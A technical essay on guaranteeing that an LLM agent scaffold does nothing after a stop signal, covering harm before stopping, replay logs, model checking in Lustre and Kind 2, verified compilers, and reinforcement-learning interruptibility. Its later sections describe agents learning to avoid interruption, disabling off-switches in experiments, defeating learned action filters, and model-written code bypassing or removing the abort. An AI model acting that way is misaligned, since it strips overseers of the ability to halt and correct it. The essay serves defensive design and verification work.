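
The formula doesn't cover what happens before STOP. Suppose each step of the agent has a 1% chance of a harmful effect, independently of the other steps, and the operator needs 50 steps to notice. The chance that all 50 steps are harmless is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of harm before the stop is about 39%. Even a perfect stop mechanism would not change this figure.

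Stopping the job still limits later damage. If nobody stops it during its 400 steps, the chance of at least one harmful effect is about 98%, and the expected number is four. Stopping after step 50 prevents an average of 3.5 of those four.

Here is the chance of harm before the stop for other values:

| Steps until the stop | 1% risk per step | 0.1% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
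| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |

Noticing mistakes ten times sooner helps about as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many. A scaffold can help the owner notice them sooner by counting effects and pausing after every fifth one until the owner confirms having looked at them. "Never more than five effects without a confirmation" is a property that must hold for every input sequence, so it can be guaranteed as firmly as the stop itself. The owner still has to look, and people who confirm things all day often stop reading them.

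The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful. Yue's agent deleted messages in bulk, so once it went wrong, nearly every step was probably harmful. In a case like that, the number of messages lost depends almost entirely on how fast the owner reacts.

### Estimating the risk while the agent runs

A scaffold might be able to detect trouble before the owner does by estimating how likely trouble is. *Reactive Probabilistic Programming* (Baudart, Mandel and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProbZelus, a synchronous language for this kind of estimate. It adds three probabilistic constructs to Zelus, a dataflow language similar to Lustre. `sample` draws a value from a distribution, `observe` takes a measurement into account, and `infer` computes how likely each possible value of an unknown quantity is, given the measurements so far.

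Baudart and colleagues' main example is a robot with an accelerometer and an occasional GPS reading. The programmer describes how the robot moves and how noisy its sensors are. In each step, `infer` updates the estimate of the robot's position, speed and acceleration, and a deterministic controller computes the next command from the previous step's estimate. They call this "inference-in-the-loop". A type system separates the probabilistic code from the deterministic code.

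For the mailbox agent, the unknown quantity could be θ, the share of deletions that the owner regrets. Suppose the programmer starts with a prior equivalent to having seen one regret in 100 deletions, and the owner then undoes three of the first 20. With a standard Bayesian model, the estimate rises from 1% to (1 + 3)/(100 + 20), or 3.3%. A controller could trigger an abort when the estimate reaches 3%. It should use the estimate from the previous instant, as the robot does, because a trigger that depended on the agent's current outputs could create the same paradox as ASK. A bad estimate might trigger the abort late or for no reason, but the owner's own STOP would still trigger the outer abort.

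θ stays constant in this model, unlike the robot's position. *Density-Based Semantics for Reactive Probabilistic Programming* (2023) describes a program transformation that prepares models with constant parameters for an optimised inference algorithm. It also gives ProbZelus a semantics in which the order of the equations doesn't matter, as in Lustre, and proves this semantics equivalent to the original.

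The programmer has to supply the probabilistic model, which is the hard part. For a robot, physics provides most of it, but nobody has comparable equations for a language model's replies. The language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). But *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of 20 tokens. That is too many for anyone to sort into harmful and harmless ones and add up the probabilities.

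That leaves crude summaries such as θ, which rely on the future resembling the past. An email with planted instructions could make the agent behave in a way that no one could predict from its first 20 deletions. So ProbZelus could provide an early warning, but it couldn't reliably estimate the remaining risk.

### The content of a signal

Esterel's stopping constructs act on whether a signal is present, but with a language model the danger is often in the signal's value. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that writes a database query, where a few extra tokens make the query select "active or pending" records instead of only "active" ones. In the mailbox scaffold, PROPOSE is the same signal whether its value is 4711 or 4712. One value may identify an old newsletter and the other a job offer, but the scaffold handles both the same way, and determinism guarantees only that it will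 do so every time.

Inputs to classical controllers have values too, but engineers can usually check whether those values make sense. If a car's speed sensor reads 900 km/h, the sensor is broken. A scaffold can make some similar checks. It could emit RISKY when a message comes from a sender on a protected list, or when the model wants to delete more than 20 messages at once. The rest of the program can then react to the presence of RISKY.

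No such check can determine whether the owner would miss a message. The scaffold could query a second model, but the answer would be one more input that might be wrong. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and the decision to finish belong in deterministic code because sampling can't guarantee that they run correctly. A synchronous scaffold puts them there, but the model still chooses which message to delete, and the owner's losses come from that choice.

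### A driving coach built from reactors

A driving coach for learners shows the difference between late and wrong replies. Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Driving Coach*, built it in Lingua Franca, an open-source framework in which components called reactors exchange messages through ports and react in a deterministic order. The car and the driver are simulated, and the driver follows a fixed script in each scenario. There are four reactors:

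- **Driver** looks at the surroundings every 100 milliseconds and controls the car with a delay of 500 milliseconds.
- **Car** computes the car's speed from the driver's and the coach's commands.
- **Environment** computes how far the car has travelled.
- **Coach** contains one reactor that calls the language model and another, the planner, that acts on the reply.

The model must answer with a single line containing a control word and an instruction for the driver. NONE leaves the driver alone, WARNING passes the instruction to the driver, and ACTUATE lets the coach control the car directly. The planner is a state machine with one mode for each word. It gives at most one correction per second to avoid overwhelming the driver.

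Prahlad and colleagues define determinism much as Berry does. They treat the model's replies, the timing of those replies and the driver's behaviour as inputs, and require exactly one outcome for each sequence of inputs. In their tests, the same inputs always led to the same behaviour, including the same missed deadlines.

The deadline is meant to deal with slow replies. If a reply takes too long, a handler runs a fallback such as emergency braking or pulling over. To set the deadline, they queried each of three Llama 3 models 300 times per scenario and took the slowest reply. In one scenario, the car starts at 10 metres per second and has to stop at a sign 100 metres ahead:

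| Model size | Deadline | Distance covered in that time at 10 m/s | Result at the stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 186 ms | 1.9 m | The car fails to stop |
| 8 billion | 250 ms | 2.5 m | The car stops, with more interventions |
| 70 billion | 613 ms | 6.1 m | The car stops nearer the sign, with fewer interventions |

The fastest model was the most dangerous because its replies were wrong, and a deadline handler can only catch late replies. The prompt gave the rules as numeric thresholds, such as choosing ACTUATE if the distance is at most 25 metres and the speed is above 2.5 metres per second. An ordinary `if` statement could apply that rule without a model, and a real coach should probably use one.

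Some replies missed the deadline even though it equaled the slowest reply time in 300 trials. Prahlad and colleagues blame the framework's overhead, the frequent model calls and the rapidly changing driving conditions. They describe the misses as relatively rare but give no count. A measured maximum doesn't guarantee an upper bound on later reply times, and the same is true of the reaction time *r* on an ordinary computer.

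The model call runs inside a reaction. In the printed code, the call appears to return the whole reply at once, so the program can presumably detect a missed deadline only after the late reply has arrived. Running the call as an external task would avoid this, because the scaffold could start the fallback while the model was still working.

STOP is much easier to design for a mailbox agent than for a car, because the agent can almost always do nothing safely. A car moving at 10 metres per second needs a fallback because doing nothing is dangerous.

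### Why replay needs a log

A developer who reruns an agent to investigate an incident may not see the same behavior again. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, doesn't solve this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which a Qwen3 model was given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

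The cause is that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab points out, much as Berry did about Unix, that the server is deterministic given all the requests it is processing, but a user can't see the other users' requests.

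The lab fixed this by making the low-level routines batch-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could still cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%.

Deterministic inference has since become much faster. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving engines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family that uses batch-invariant routines throughout training and inference. But serving engines aren't deterministic by default. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a standard engine, its answers to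 33 of 1,319 maths problems changed.

Besides batching, reusing earlier computations can also change a model's output. Servers do this to save time because agents resend the whole conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect on 80 tool-use tasks, with one request at a time and temperature zero. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. For one Qwen model, runs with and without reuse diverged in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. *BlockLock* (2026) found variation even for single requests with a fixed seed. The variation disappeared when the researchers restricted which attention routines the software could choose. Some models don't offer the temperature setting. For example, OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists it as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7.

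None of this affects the stop formula, which already allows for any reply at any time. But it does mean that a faithful replay has to use recorded replies. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accordingly treats the model call as the one input that stays nondeterministic, and records its output. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists what a reliable replay needs:

1. The task, the code and the configuration stay the same.
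2. The agent software behaves deterministically, given its state and inputs.
3. The log contains every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the agent's state.
4. Before the replay uses a recorded result, it checks that the result belongs to the current request.

A synchronous scaffold makes the second and third conditions easier to meet. The log only has to list the inputs of each instant, because these determine everything else, including how the parallel branches interact. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a runtime that relies more on programmers' discipline. There, code that reacts to events must not read the clock or generate random numbers directly, and a violation shows up only when a strict replay diverges from the log. An Esterel program receives time as a signal such as SECOND, so it doesn't need to read the clock, although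 ordinary functions such as `extend` could still do so.

A log is also useful for testing. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays part of a recorded run and executes the rest with new code, which turns an old failure into a regression test. On six recorded failures with simulated model calls, a full replay needed no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row.

A developer could test STOP in a similar way by replaying a recorded run of 200 instants 200 times, with STOP in a different instant each time, and checking that no effect follows. Each replay matches the original run until STOP because the inputs are the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that recorded responses aren't enough if the agent sends different requests during a replay. That doesn't happen here because the scaffold sends the model no requests after STOP.

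### Structure that changes at run time

An Esterel compiler needs the whole program in advance, including the number of parallel branches and the signals that connect them. But a lead agent may start three subagents in one run and thirty in the next. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur et al., 2026) showed that Qwen models can define and change their own concurrent routines while running, though not yet reliably. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), a program written by the model does all the orchestration.

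A fixed program can still handle much of this. A developer could compile a scaffold with 16 identical subagent slots and make a seventeenth subagent wait for a free one. A plan can be plain data, such as a list of steps in the model's reply that a fixed loop works through. In both designs, F stays the same and the stop formula applies unchanged.

Berry and Serrano's HipHop is more flexible because it lets programs build new HipHop code while they run, and even change a HipHop program between two reactions. F can then change during a job, so the formula has to hold for every program that the scaffold might become. Strong abort helps because its definition applies to any block, including one that doesn't exist yet. If the outer abort and the output stage stay fixed and only the planner inside can change, STOP ends whatever the planner has become. But if a reply could replace the whole program,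 the model could remove the abort, and premise 4 would be false.

The new code needs limits even inside the abort. HipHop's `atom&` statement runs any host-language expression within a reaction. A planner written by the model could use it to delete a message directly, bypassing the output stage, or to start an endless computation that blocks STOP. A scaffold that accepts such code should therefore allow only a short list of statements, such as waiting, sequencing and emitting PROPOSE, and reject any non-constructive program before running it.

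## Proving that nothing happens after a stop

The stop formula covers every possible sequence of inputs, and there are infinitely many. A developer can still check it completely with a model checker, a tool that works out every state a program can reach. This is realistic because the control part of a scaffold has few states.

### The observer

In Lustre, the developer writes the property as another Lustre program. A synchronous observer is a node that runs beside the program, reads its inputs and outputs, and computes a Boolean that should be true in every instant. Berry credits the method to Nicolas Halbwachs, one of Lustre's designers. The stop property takes two equations:

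```
node observer(STOP, effect: bool) returns (ok: bool);
var stopped: bool;
let
  stopped = STOP or (false -> pre stopped);
  ok = not (stopped and effect);
tel
```

`stopped` becomes true in the instant of STOP and stays true, because `pre` carries its previous value into each new instant. The stop formula compared two instants, *s* and *t*, but the observer only has to check the current one.

`effect` has to be true whenever the scaffold orders any effect, so the developer defines it by joining the start signals of all the tools with `or`. If the calendar tool is missing from that definition, the proof can succeed even if the agent keeps creating appointments after STOP.

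Now the observer needs something to observe. This node reduces a strong abort with an immediate trigger to its influence on effects:

```
node strong(STOP, request: bool) returns (effect: bool);
var alive: bool;
let
  alive = (true -> pre alive) and not STOP;
  effect = request and alive;
tel
```

`request` is true when the code inside the abort would order an effect if nobody stopped it. For a weak abort, the block gets one last instant, so the last equation uses the previous value of `alive`:

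```
  effect = request and (true -> pre alive);
```

Here are both versions on the four-message job, with a request in every instant and STOP in instant 3:

| Instant | STOP | `stopped` | Strong: `effect` | Strong: `ok` | Weak: `effect` | Weak: `ok` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true | true | **false** |
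| 4 | false | true | false | true | false | true |

The weak version fails in instant 3, when it sends M3. `ok` becomes true again in instant 4, but one false value is enough to break the property. A model checker would probably report a shorter counterexample, with STOP and `request` both true in instant 1.

The observer also catches the delayed form of strong abort, which ignores a STOP in its first instant. In Lustre, that form is `alive = true -> (pre alive and not STOP)`. A tester who always presses Stop halfway through a job would not see it ignore a STOP.

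### How the tools search

One of the methods in Berry's lecture computes the set of reachable states. It starts from the initial state and keeps adding every state that the program can reach in one more instant:

```
R(0)   = the initial state
R(i+1) = R(i) together with next(R(i), V)
```

V is the set of allowed inputs. When a round adds no new states, the set of reachable states is complete. For the strong scaffold and its observer, a state consists of the previous values of `alive` and `stopped`. The search starts with (true, false). A STOP leads to (false, true), and no input leads to any other state, so the search ends after two rounds. The four combinations of STOP and `request` in each of the two states give eight cases, and `ok` is true in all of them.

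Real programs have too many states to list like this, so the tools store whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs of yes-or-no tests. If the search reaches a bad state, the tool works backwards from it to find a sequence of inputs that leads there. Dassault Aviation used this method on a large scale for Esterel software, and chip makers such as Intel used it for control circuits.

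Bounded model checking turns the question into a formula instead. The tool writes out the equations for one instant, then two, then three, and asks a solver each time whether some choice of inputs makes `ok` false. A SAT solver handles Boolean formulas, and an SMT solver also handles data such as integers. For the first instant, the two scaffolds give:

```
weak:    STOP and request                  (both true: a bug)
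strong:  STOP and request and not STOP     (impossible)
```

This finds any bug eventually, but as Berry says, nobody knows when. A search that finds nothing in 50 instants leaves instant 51 open.

Induction closes that gap. *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* explains *k*-induction, the version most Lustre tools start from. The solver shows that the property holds in the first *k* instants, and then that whenever it has held for *k* instants in a row, it also holds in the next one.

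Surprisingly, plain *k*-induction fails on the strong scaffold for every *k*. The second step may start from any state, including ones the program never reaches. Suppose `alive` and `stopped` are both true. With no request, `ok` stays true for as many instants as the solver likes, and then a request makes it false. Kahsai and Tinelli (2011), in *PKind*, call this kind of result a spurious counterexample. The usual remedy is to increase *k*, which is useless here. Their other remedy is to prove an extra fact first and add it to the hypothesis. In this case the fact is:

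```
alive = not stopped
```

The invariant holds in the first instant, because `alive` is then `not STOP` and `stopped` is `STOP`. If it holds in one instant, it holds in the next, because a STOP makes `alive` false and `stopped` true, and without a STOP, neither changes. Therefore `effect` can be true only when `stopped` is false, which is the property we wanted to prove.

Newer methods, such as IC3 (also called property-directed reachability), look for such facts automatically. By default, Kind 2, an open-source model checker for Lustre, runs IC3 in parallel with bounded model checking, two kinds of *k*-induction and several searches for extra facts, so a developer wouldn't normally have to find `alive = not stopped` by hand.

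### Tools and program size

Version 3.0.0 of Kind 2, announced in June (Kind 2, 2026), can write out its safety proofs in the format of the solver cvc5. A separate program can then check the proof of the stop property, so nobody has to rely on Kind 2 alone. The release also supports machine integers of any bit width. The stop property uses only Booleans, but a cap on deletions per hour would need a counter. Many model checkers treat integers as unlimited, whereas a real counter can overflow and turn negative.

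The commercial alternative is SCADE's Design Verifier. Ansys' *Introduction to Formal Verification and SCADE Suite Design Verifier* (2025) describes it as a model checker built on a commercial proof engine, with bounded model checking, *k*-induction and IC3. Engineers write the properties in the Scade language itself. SCADE now belongs to the chip-design company Synopsys, which was still promoting it in March 2026 (Synopsys, 2026).

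Esterel has weaker tool support for verification. The v5 compiler is still free to download and had a BDD-based verifier, but the industrial v7 version is no longer available. A developer who writes the scaffold in Esterel or HipHop.js and wants a current model checker would probably have to rewrite the control part in Lustre or Scade. The proof would then apply to the rewritten version, and someone would have to check that this version matches the original program. Khan's proofs about the external gate left a similar gap between model and code.

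Ansys admits that model checking does not scale up easily, and lists running out of memory as a possible outcome of a run. Learn-Heptagon, an online teaching tool that uses Kind 2, takes a few seconds on student exercises, which are about as complex as the core of the mailbox scaffold. But a scaffold with 16 subagent slots, each of which can be in five states, has 5¹⁶ or about 150 billion combinations. BDDs and solvers don't visit these one by one, so the number alone doesn't rule out a proof, but this kind of growth can make one infeasible.

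The two nodes above avoid the problem because they treat `request` as a free input, without modeling how it is produced. The proof therefore covers every possible sequence of requests, whether from one planner or thirty subagents. The developer can leave the planner out of the model, provided that every command that causes an effect has to pass the `alive` test first.

### What the checker may assume

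Leaving an input completely free is often impossible. In his lecture, Berry checks that a lift never travels with its door open. The observer, which fits on one slide, records the cabin as running from Start until CabinStopped and raises an alarm if the door opens during that time or was still open at the start.

But a checker that may choose any inputs will also choose absurd ones, such as a lift that jumps from the ground floor to the third. Berry therefore adds a program that describes the environment, and asks the checker to consider only the input sequences it accepts. Some of its rules are:

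- After floor *i*, the next floor is *i* + 1 or *i* − 1.
- The cabin reaches no floor between a stop and the next start.
- The timer expires at most once each time it starts.
- The door is never open and closed at once.

These rules take up six slides. Berry calls the work of describing an environment long and delicate, though instructive.

Rules about a language model lack the justification that physics gives to the rules for a lift, so the safe choice is to assume nothing about the model's replies. Khan's tests with Llama already contradict the assumption that a reply names an existing tool. The next version of a model could also break any rule that the current one obeys, such as never proposing the same deletion again after a refusal. Assuming nothing is easy in Kind 2 because inputs are free unless the developer restricts them, and its `any` operator, added in version 2.2.0, stands for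 an arbitrary stream of values inside a program.

The strong scaffold passes with no assumptions. The weak one passes too if the developer adds a single line to its contract, the part of a Kind 2 program that lists what a node assumes and guarantees:

```
assume not (STOP and request);
```

This assumption excludes the one case in which the weak abort fails. The tool would then report a valid proof, but the agent would still send the message whenever a request and a stop coincide. After one violation, the contract also guarantees nothing for the rest of the run, because in Kind 2 `assume` means that the condition has held in every instant so far. Kind 2 can also generate assumptions that make a property true. For a stop property, a developer should treat any assumption it suggests about requests as a description of the bug.

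A proof can also succeed trivially, since a scaffold that never deletes anything passes the observer. Berry exposes this by asking the checker to prove something obviously false. For the lift, the claim is that it can't visit every floor and open its door there, and the counterexample doubles as a test run. For the mailbox agent, the claim would be "the scaffold never deletes a message", and the checker should return a sequence that ends in a deletion. *The JKind Model Checker* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes a second way to spot the problem. JKind, another model checker for Lustre, traces a proven property to the parts of the program that the proof uses. If the proof of the stop property doesn't use the equation for `alive`, something is wrong.

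### A proof about agents that exchange messages

Other researchers have proved properties of agent software while assuming little about the model. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, study groups of agents that send each other messages. A message sequence chart has one vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. A developer writes a single global workflow in their language, and a tool called ZipperGen derives a separate program for each participant.

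In the ZipperGen example, a planner sends its plan to a human reviewer and an executor, and an orchestrator waits for both answers. If the orchestrator accepted whichever message came first, it could receive the executor's result when its program needed the review, and get stuck. ZipperGen makes the planner send the orchestrator its choice of workflow branch, which determines what the orchestrator waits for.

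Bollig and colleagues prove two things, and the proof assistant Lean has checked both proofs:

1. The separate programs behave like the global workflow, apart from the extra control messages.
2. They never deadlock, meaning that every partial run can be extended to a complete one.

Model calls, tools and human decisions count as functions with unknown contents. The proofs cover only finite runs and assume that these functions return values of the right type, that messages on each channel arrive in order, and that the workflow's loops end.

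A small experiment shows that the guarantee depends little on the quality of the model. Models had to write workflows that compute an arithmetic expression with three calculators. ZipperGen accepted all ten of GPT-4.1's workflows on the first attempt, and all ten ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer. In the other four, the model had misapplied a rule about division by zero.

The workflow language has messages, actions, sequences, conditions and loops, but no way to end a running block from outside. Handling model calls that never return would require timeouts, which Bollig and colleagues leave to future work. A developer could have the orchestrator check for a stop at the start of each loop round, but a model call or tool already running would have to finish first.

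Deadlock freedom is in some ways the opposite of what a stop needs, because it guarantees that a run can always continue to its end, while STOP cuts the run short wherever it is. If an operator kills the planner, the theorem no longer applies to the other participants, and they may wait forever for the planner's messages. In a synchronous program, one abort ends all the branches in the same instant. The language that guarantees deadlock freedom would still be useful for approvals, because a workflow can require a human decision before a tool call, and the derived programs keep that order.

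### From the source to the machine

Every proof so far is about the source program. Premise 5 requires the running code, which a compiler produces from that source, to behave the same way.

For Esterel, the formal work has advanced since 2019. Rieg and Berry (2025), in *Towards a Coq-verified Chain of Esterel Semantics*, connect four definitions of the language, each closer to what a compiler does:

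| Link | State of the proof |
|---|---|
| Constructive semantics to logical semantics | Proved: every constructive reaction is also a logically coherent one |
| Constructive semantics to state semantics, which marks active statements instead of rewriting the program | Proved in both directions |
| State semantics to microstep semantics, which follows information through a single reaction | Proved in this direction: microsteps reproduce every reaction, with the same outputs |
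| Microstep semantics to the circuits that the v5 and v7 compilers generate | Not yet proved |

The proofs run to about 13,000 lines, and writing them revealed only the odd typo in Berry's draft book, which is reassuring after twenty years without proofs. But they don't cover loops or data, and the mailbox scaffold has two loops and passes text. Loops are hard to handle because a loop's body can end and restart in the same instant, so a signal declared inside it can have two statuses in that instant. The compilers have ways to deal with this, but the machine-checked proofs don't cover these methods yet. Rieg and Berry expect adding data to be conceptually easy. For now, anyone running an Esterel scaffold relies on an unverified compiler.

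Lustre has a verified one, Vélus. It builds on CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof. Bourke, Pesin and Pouzet, in *Verified Compilation of Synchronous Dataflow with State Machines*, extended it with automata, which make the strong scaffold easy to read:

```
automaton initially Running
  state Running do effect = request;
    unless STOP then Halted
  state Halted do effect = false;
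end
```

A single keyword selects the kind of abort. `unless` marks a strong transition, which leaves the state before it runs, and `until` marks a weak transition, which lets the state run one last time.

The correctness theorem for Vélus applies when compilation succeeds, the inputs have the right types and the source program maps the inputs to certain outputs. The assembly code then alternates forever between loading those inputs and storing those outputs. Together with a model checker's proof that the source program has the stop property, this means that the assembly code never stores a true `effect` after it has loaded a true STOP.

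The theorem doesn't apply if the source program has no defined output, for example because it divides by zero. Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet prove in *Functional Stream Semantics for a Synchronous Block-Diagram Compiler* that the compiler's own checks rule out every run-time error except those from arithmetic and logical operators. Their new semantics doesn't yet include automata, but the two-equation version of the scaffold doesn't need them, and its `and` and `not` operators on Booleans shouldn't cause such errors. A program that also computes averages would need a separate check.

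Vélus and Kind 2 accept slightly different versions of Lustre, so a developer who used both would have to translate between them. A careful reader can compare the two versions of a five-line program, but for a larger scaffold the translation would also need to be verified.

A third option is SCADE, whose compiler is certified under DO-178C, a standard for avionics software. Certification means that an authority has accepted evidence about how the compiler was developed and tested, not that the compiler has been mathematically proved correct. The compiler has a long record of use in aircraft, and the toolset, which has several hundred industrial customers, also includes automata and a model checker. For a company that already has a licence, SCADE is probably the most practical choice.

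Premise 5 is therefore well supported for a small core written in Lustre or Scade. For HipHop.js, the easiest option to connect to an existing agent, the premise depends on ordinary testing.

### What the proofs take for granted

Even with Vélus, the proof ends where the code loads its inputs and stores its outputs. Something has to put the operator's click into the variable for STOP, and something has to turn a stored `effect` into a request to the mail server. Rieg and Berry likewise place the code that calls the reaction outside the scope of their work. For the mailbox agent, at least these parts remain trusted:

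| Part | What it has to do | A fault that no proof above would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Event loop | Deliver inputs and start reactions | It starts a reaction only when the model replies, so STOP waits |
| Drivers | Connect variables to buttons and tools | The stop button sets the variable for Pause |
| Task handlers | Start and kill tools | The kill function reports success while the tool carries on |
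| Operating system | Run the scaffold and confine the tools | A confined tool finds a way out |
| Network | Carry STOP and the kill signals | STOP never arrives |

The event loop, drivers and task handlers are ordinary code that someone writes for each scaffold. I would guess that most faults are there, because compilers with thousands of users get much more testing than a driver with one user.

The observer can help with these parts too, because it also works on a recorded run. Kind 2 3.0.0 includes a monitor that checks whether a given trace satisfies a contract. A developer could log every STOP at the button and every request as it leaves for the mail server, then run the two equations on that log. If STOP appears in instant 212 and a new deletion leaves in instant 213, `ok` is false, and the fault must lie in the code around the verified core. This check finds the fault only after the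 message has gone, so it is best done during testing, with a mailbox nobody needs.

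## Whether a trained model can learn to avoid being stopped

A proof that treats the model's replies as free inputs covers every model, including one that is trained further after the proof is done. This establishes much of premise 6, which says that further training doesn't make the other premises false. But the proof only matters once the owner presses Stop, and a model could learn to work in ways that make the owner press it late or never.

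### After STOP and before it

Training changes how likely each input sequence is, but it doesn't change V, the set of sequences on which the scaffold orders an effect after STOP, so if V is empty before training, it is still empty afterward.

If V isn't empty, training can turn a rare failure into a common one. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Suppose the abort doesn't stop calls to unknown tools, and an agent that continues after a stop gets a higher reward because it finishes the job. A reply with such a call that occurred once in 100,000 attempts could then become frequent. A gap in the confinement that premise 1 requires would carry the same risk.

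The model must first find the gap by chance, though. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) points out that RL can reward an action only if the agent takes it. In its experiments, when switching to a different action was rare in the original training text, RL made it even rarer. This is somewhat reassuring, but a large training run gives the model many chances to find the gap.

Premise 6 therefore holds for the stop mechanism if V is empty, the confinement holds, and neither the model nor the training process can change the scaffold. The last condition excludes filters that are trained networks. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter on its actions. The test `not STOP` has no such weakness.

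The model can still influence what happens before STOP, and whether STOP comes at all, because it chooses the order of its work, including which folders to start with, and words its own progress reports. If an agent deletes 400 messages before it reports, the owner has little left to stop, even though the scaffold's guarantee still held. The scaffold can help by building the progress report from its own log of effects, but it can't ensure that the owner presses STOP.

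The scaffold therefore provides interruptibility in the first sense. What happens before STOP depends partly on the third sense, which is whether the model tends to avoid interruptions. Perez sees real progress on this problem but no robust solution yet.

### Two routes

Suppose a developer trains the mailbox agent with RL, and in each episode (one attempt at a job) the agent can take one of two routes. On route A it tidies the inbox, which earns a reward of 10 if it finishes. In half of these episodes the owner presses Stop because they need the inbox, regardless of how well the agent is working, and the episode earns nothing. On route B the agent tidies an old archive that nobody looks at, which earns 8, and the owner never presses Stop.

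The developer gave A the higher reward because a tidy inbox is worth more. But if training counts stopped episodes as zero, A averages 5 and B averages 8, so the agent learns B. It learns to work where nobody presses the stop button, even though it has no representation of the button and no goal of defeating it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) opens with much the same problem. A warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so going outside earns only 0.5 on average.

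Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, instead of an event in the world:

```
with probability θ(t) · I(s):   follow the interruption policy
otherwise:                      follow the agent's own policy
```

An interruption rule calls for a stop in situation s with probability I(s), and the agent obeys at time t with probability θ(t). A learning method is safely interruptible if, for every interruption rule and interruption policy, there is a schedule with θ(t) rising to 1 under which the agent's own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

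Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. Both are classic methods that keep a table of values, one for each action in each situation. On route A, the agent's next action is either "continue", worth 10, or "halt", worth 0, which the interruption forces on it. The methods differ in which next action they use to value A:

| Method | Next action it uses | Value of A | Learned route |
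|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | 10 | A |
| Sarsa | The one that happened | 5 | B |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | 10 | A |

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also introduces Safe Sarsa, a small modification of Sarsa, and proves that it is safely interruptible. All of the paper's proofs assume a finite set of situations that the agent can visit repeatedly.

Q-learning succeeds here because its data record the halt as a separate action. If the data instead show "continue" followed by nothing, then "continue" averages 5 and Q-learning also picks B. To prevent this, the developer would have to discard the interrupted transitions (the individual steps used in training), which again leaves "continue" at 10 and B at 8. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test in which the interruption freezes the agent in its cell, and notes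 that the 2016 solution relies on overriding actions instead.

The condition on θ is awkward for anyone who wants a dependable stop button, because it allows the agent to ignore some stops during training. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules is θ(t) = 1 − c/log t. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent still ignores about 7% of stops after a million steps. It has to ignore some because an agent that is always interrupted at the same point never finds out what lies beyond it. A scaffold that always obeys STOP has θ = 1 from the start. That does no harm in the two-route example, where half of the A episodes finish. But if the owner stopped every A episode, the agent would never see the 10, and the theorem wouldn't help. A developer could get around this by training in a sandbox, where ignoring a stop hurts nobody.

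### Which methods adapt to interventions

Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to any situation in which the executed action may differ from the one the agent chose. They added a function P(a | π, s) to the standard RL model, which gives the probability that action a occurs in situation s when the agent's policy is π. In the simple case of a scaffold with STOP present, "no effect" occurs with probability 1 whatever the policy.

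An agent can adapt to such interventions in two ways. It can move towards situations where they are rarer, as on route B, or it can adjust its immediate choice so that it doesn't trigger the intervention. Langlois and Everitt worked out which methods have an incentive to do either:

| What the method optimises | Example | Seeks situations with fewer interventions | Adjusts its immediate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
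| Total reward received | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Value of the best next action | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value of the policy's own next action | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Value of the next action that occurred | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Langlois and Everitt then tested the four methods on a version of Leike and colleagues' off-switch test, with 15 training runs each. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left the off switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Virtual Sarsa wavered towards the end of training, which they attributed to instability.

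This corrected an earlier explanation by Leike and colleagues, who had attributed the difference to whether a method learns from the behaviour of its current policy ("on-policy") or can learn from other behaviour ("off-policy"). Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but still ignores interventions.

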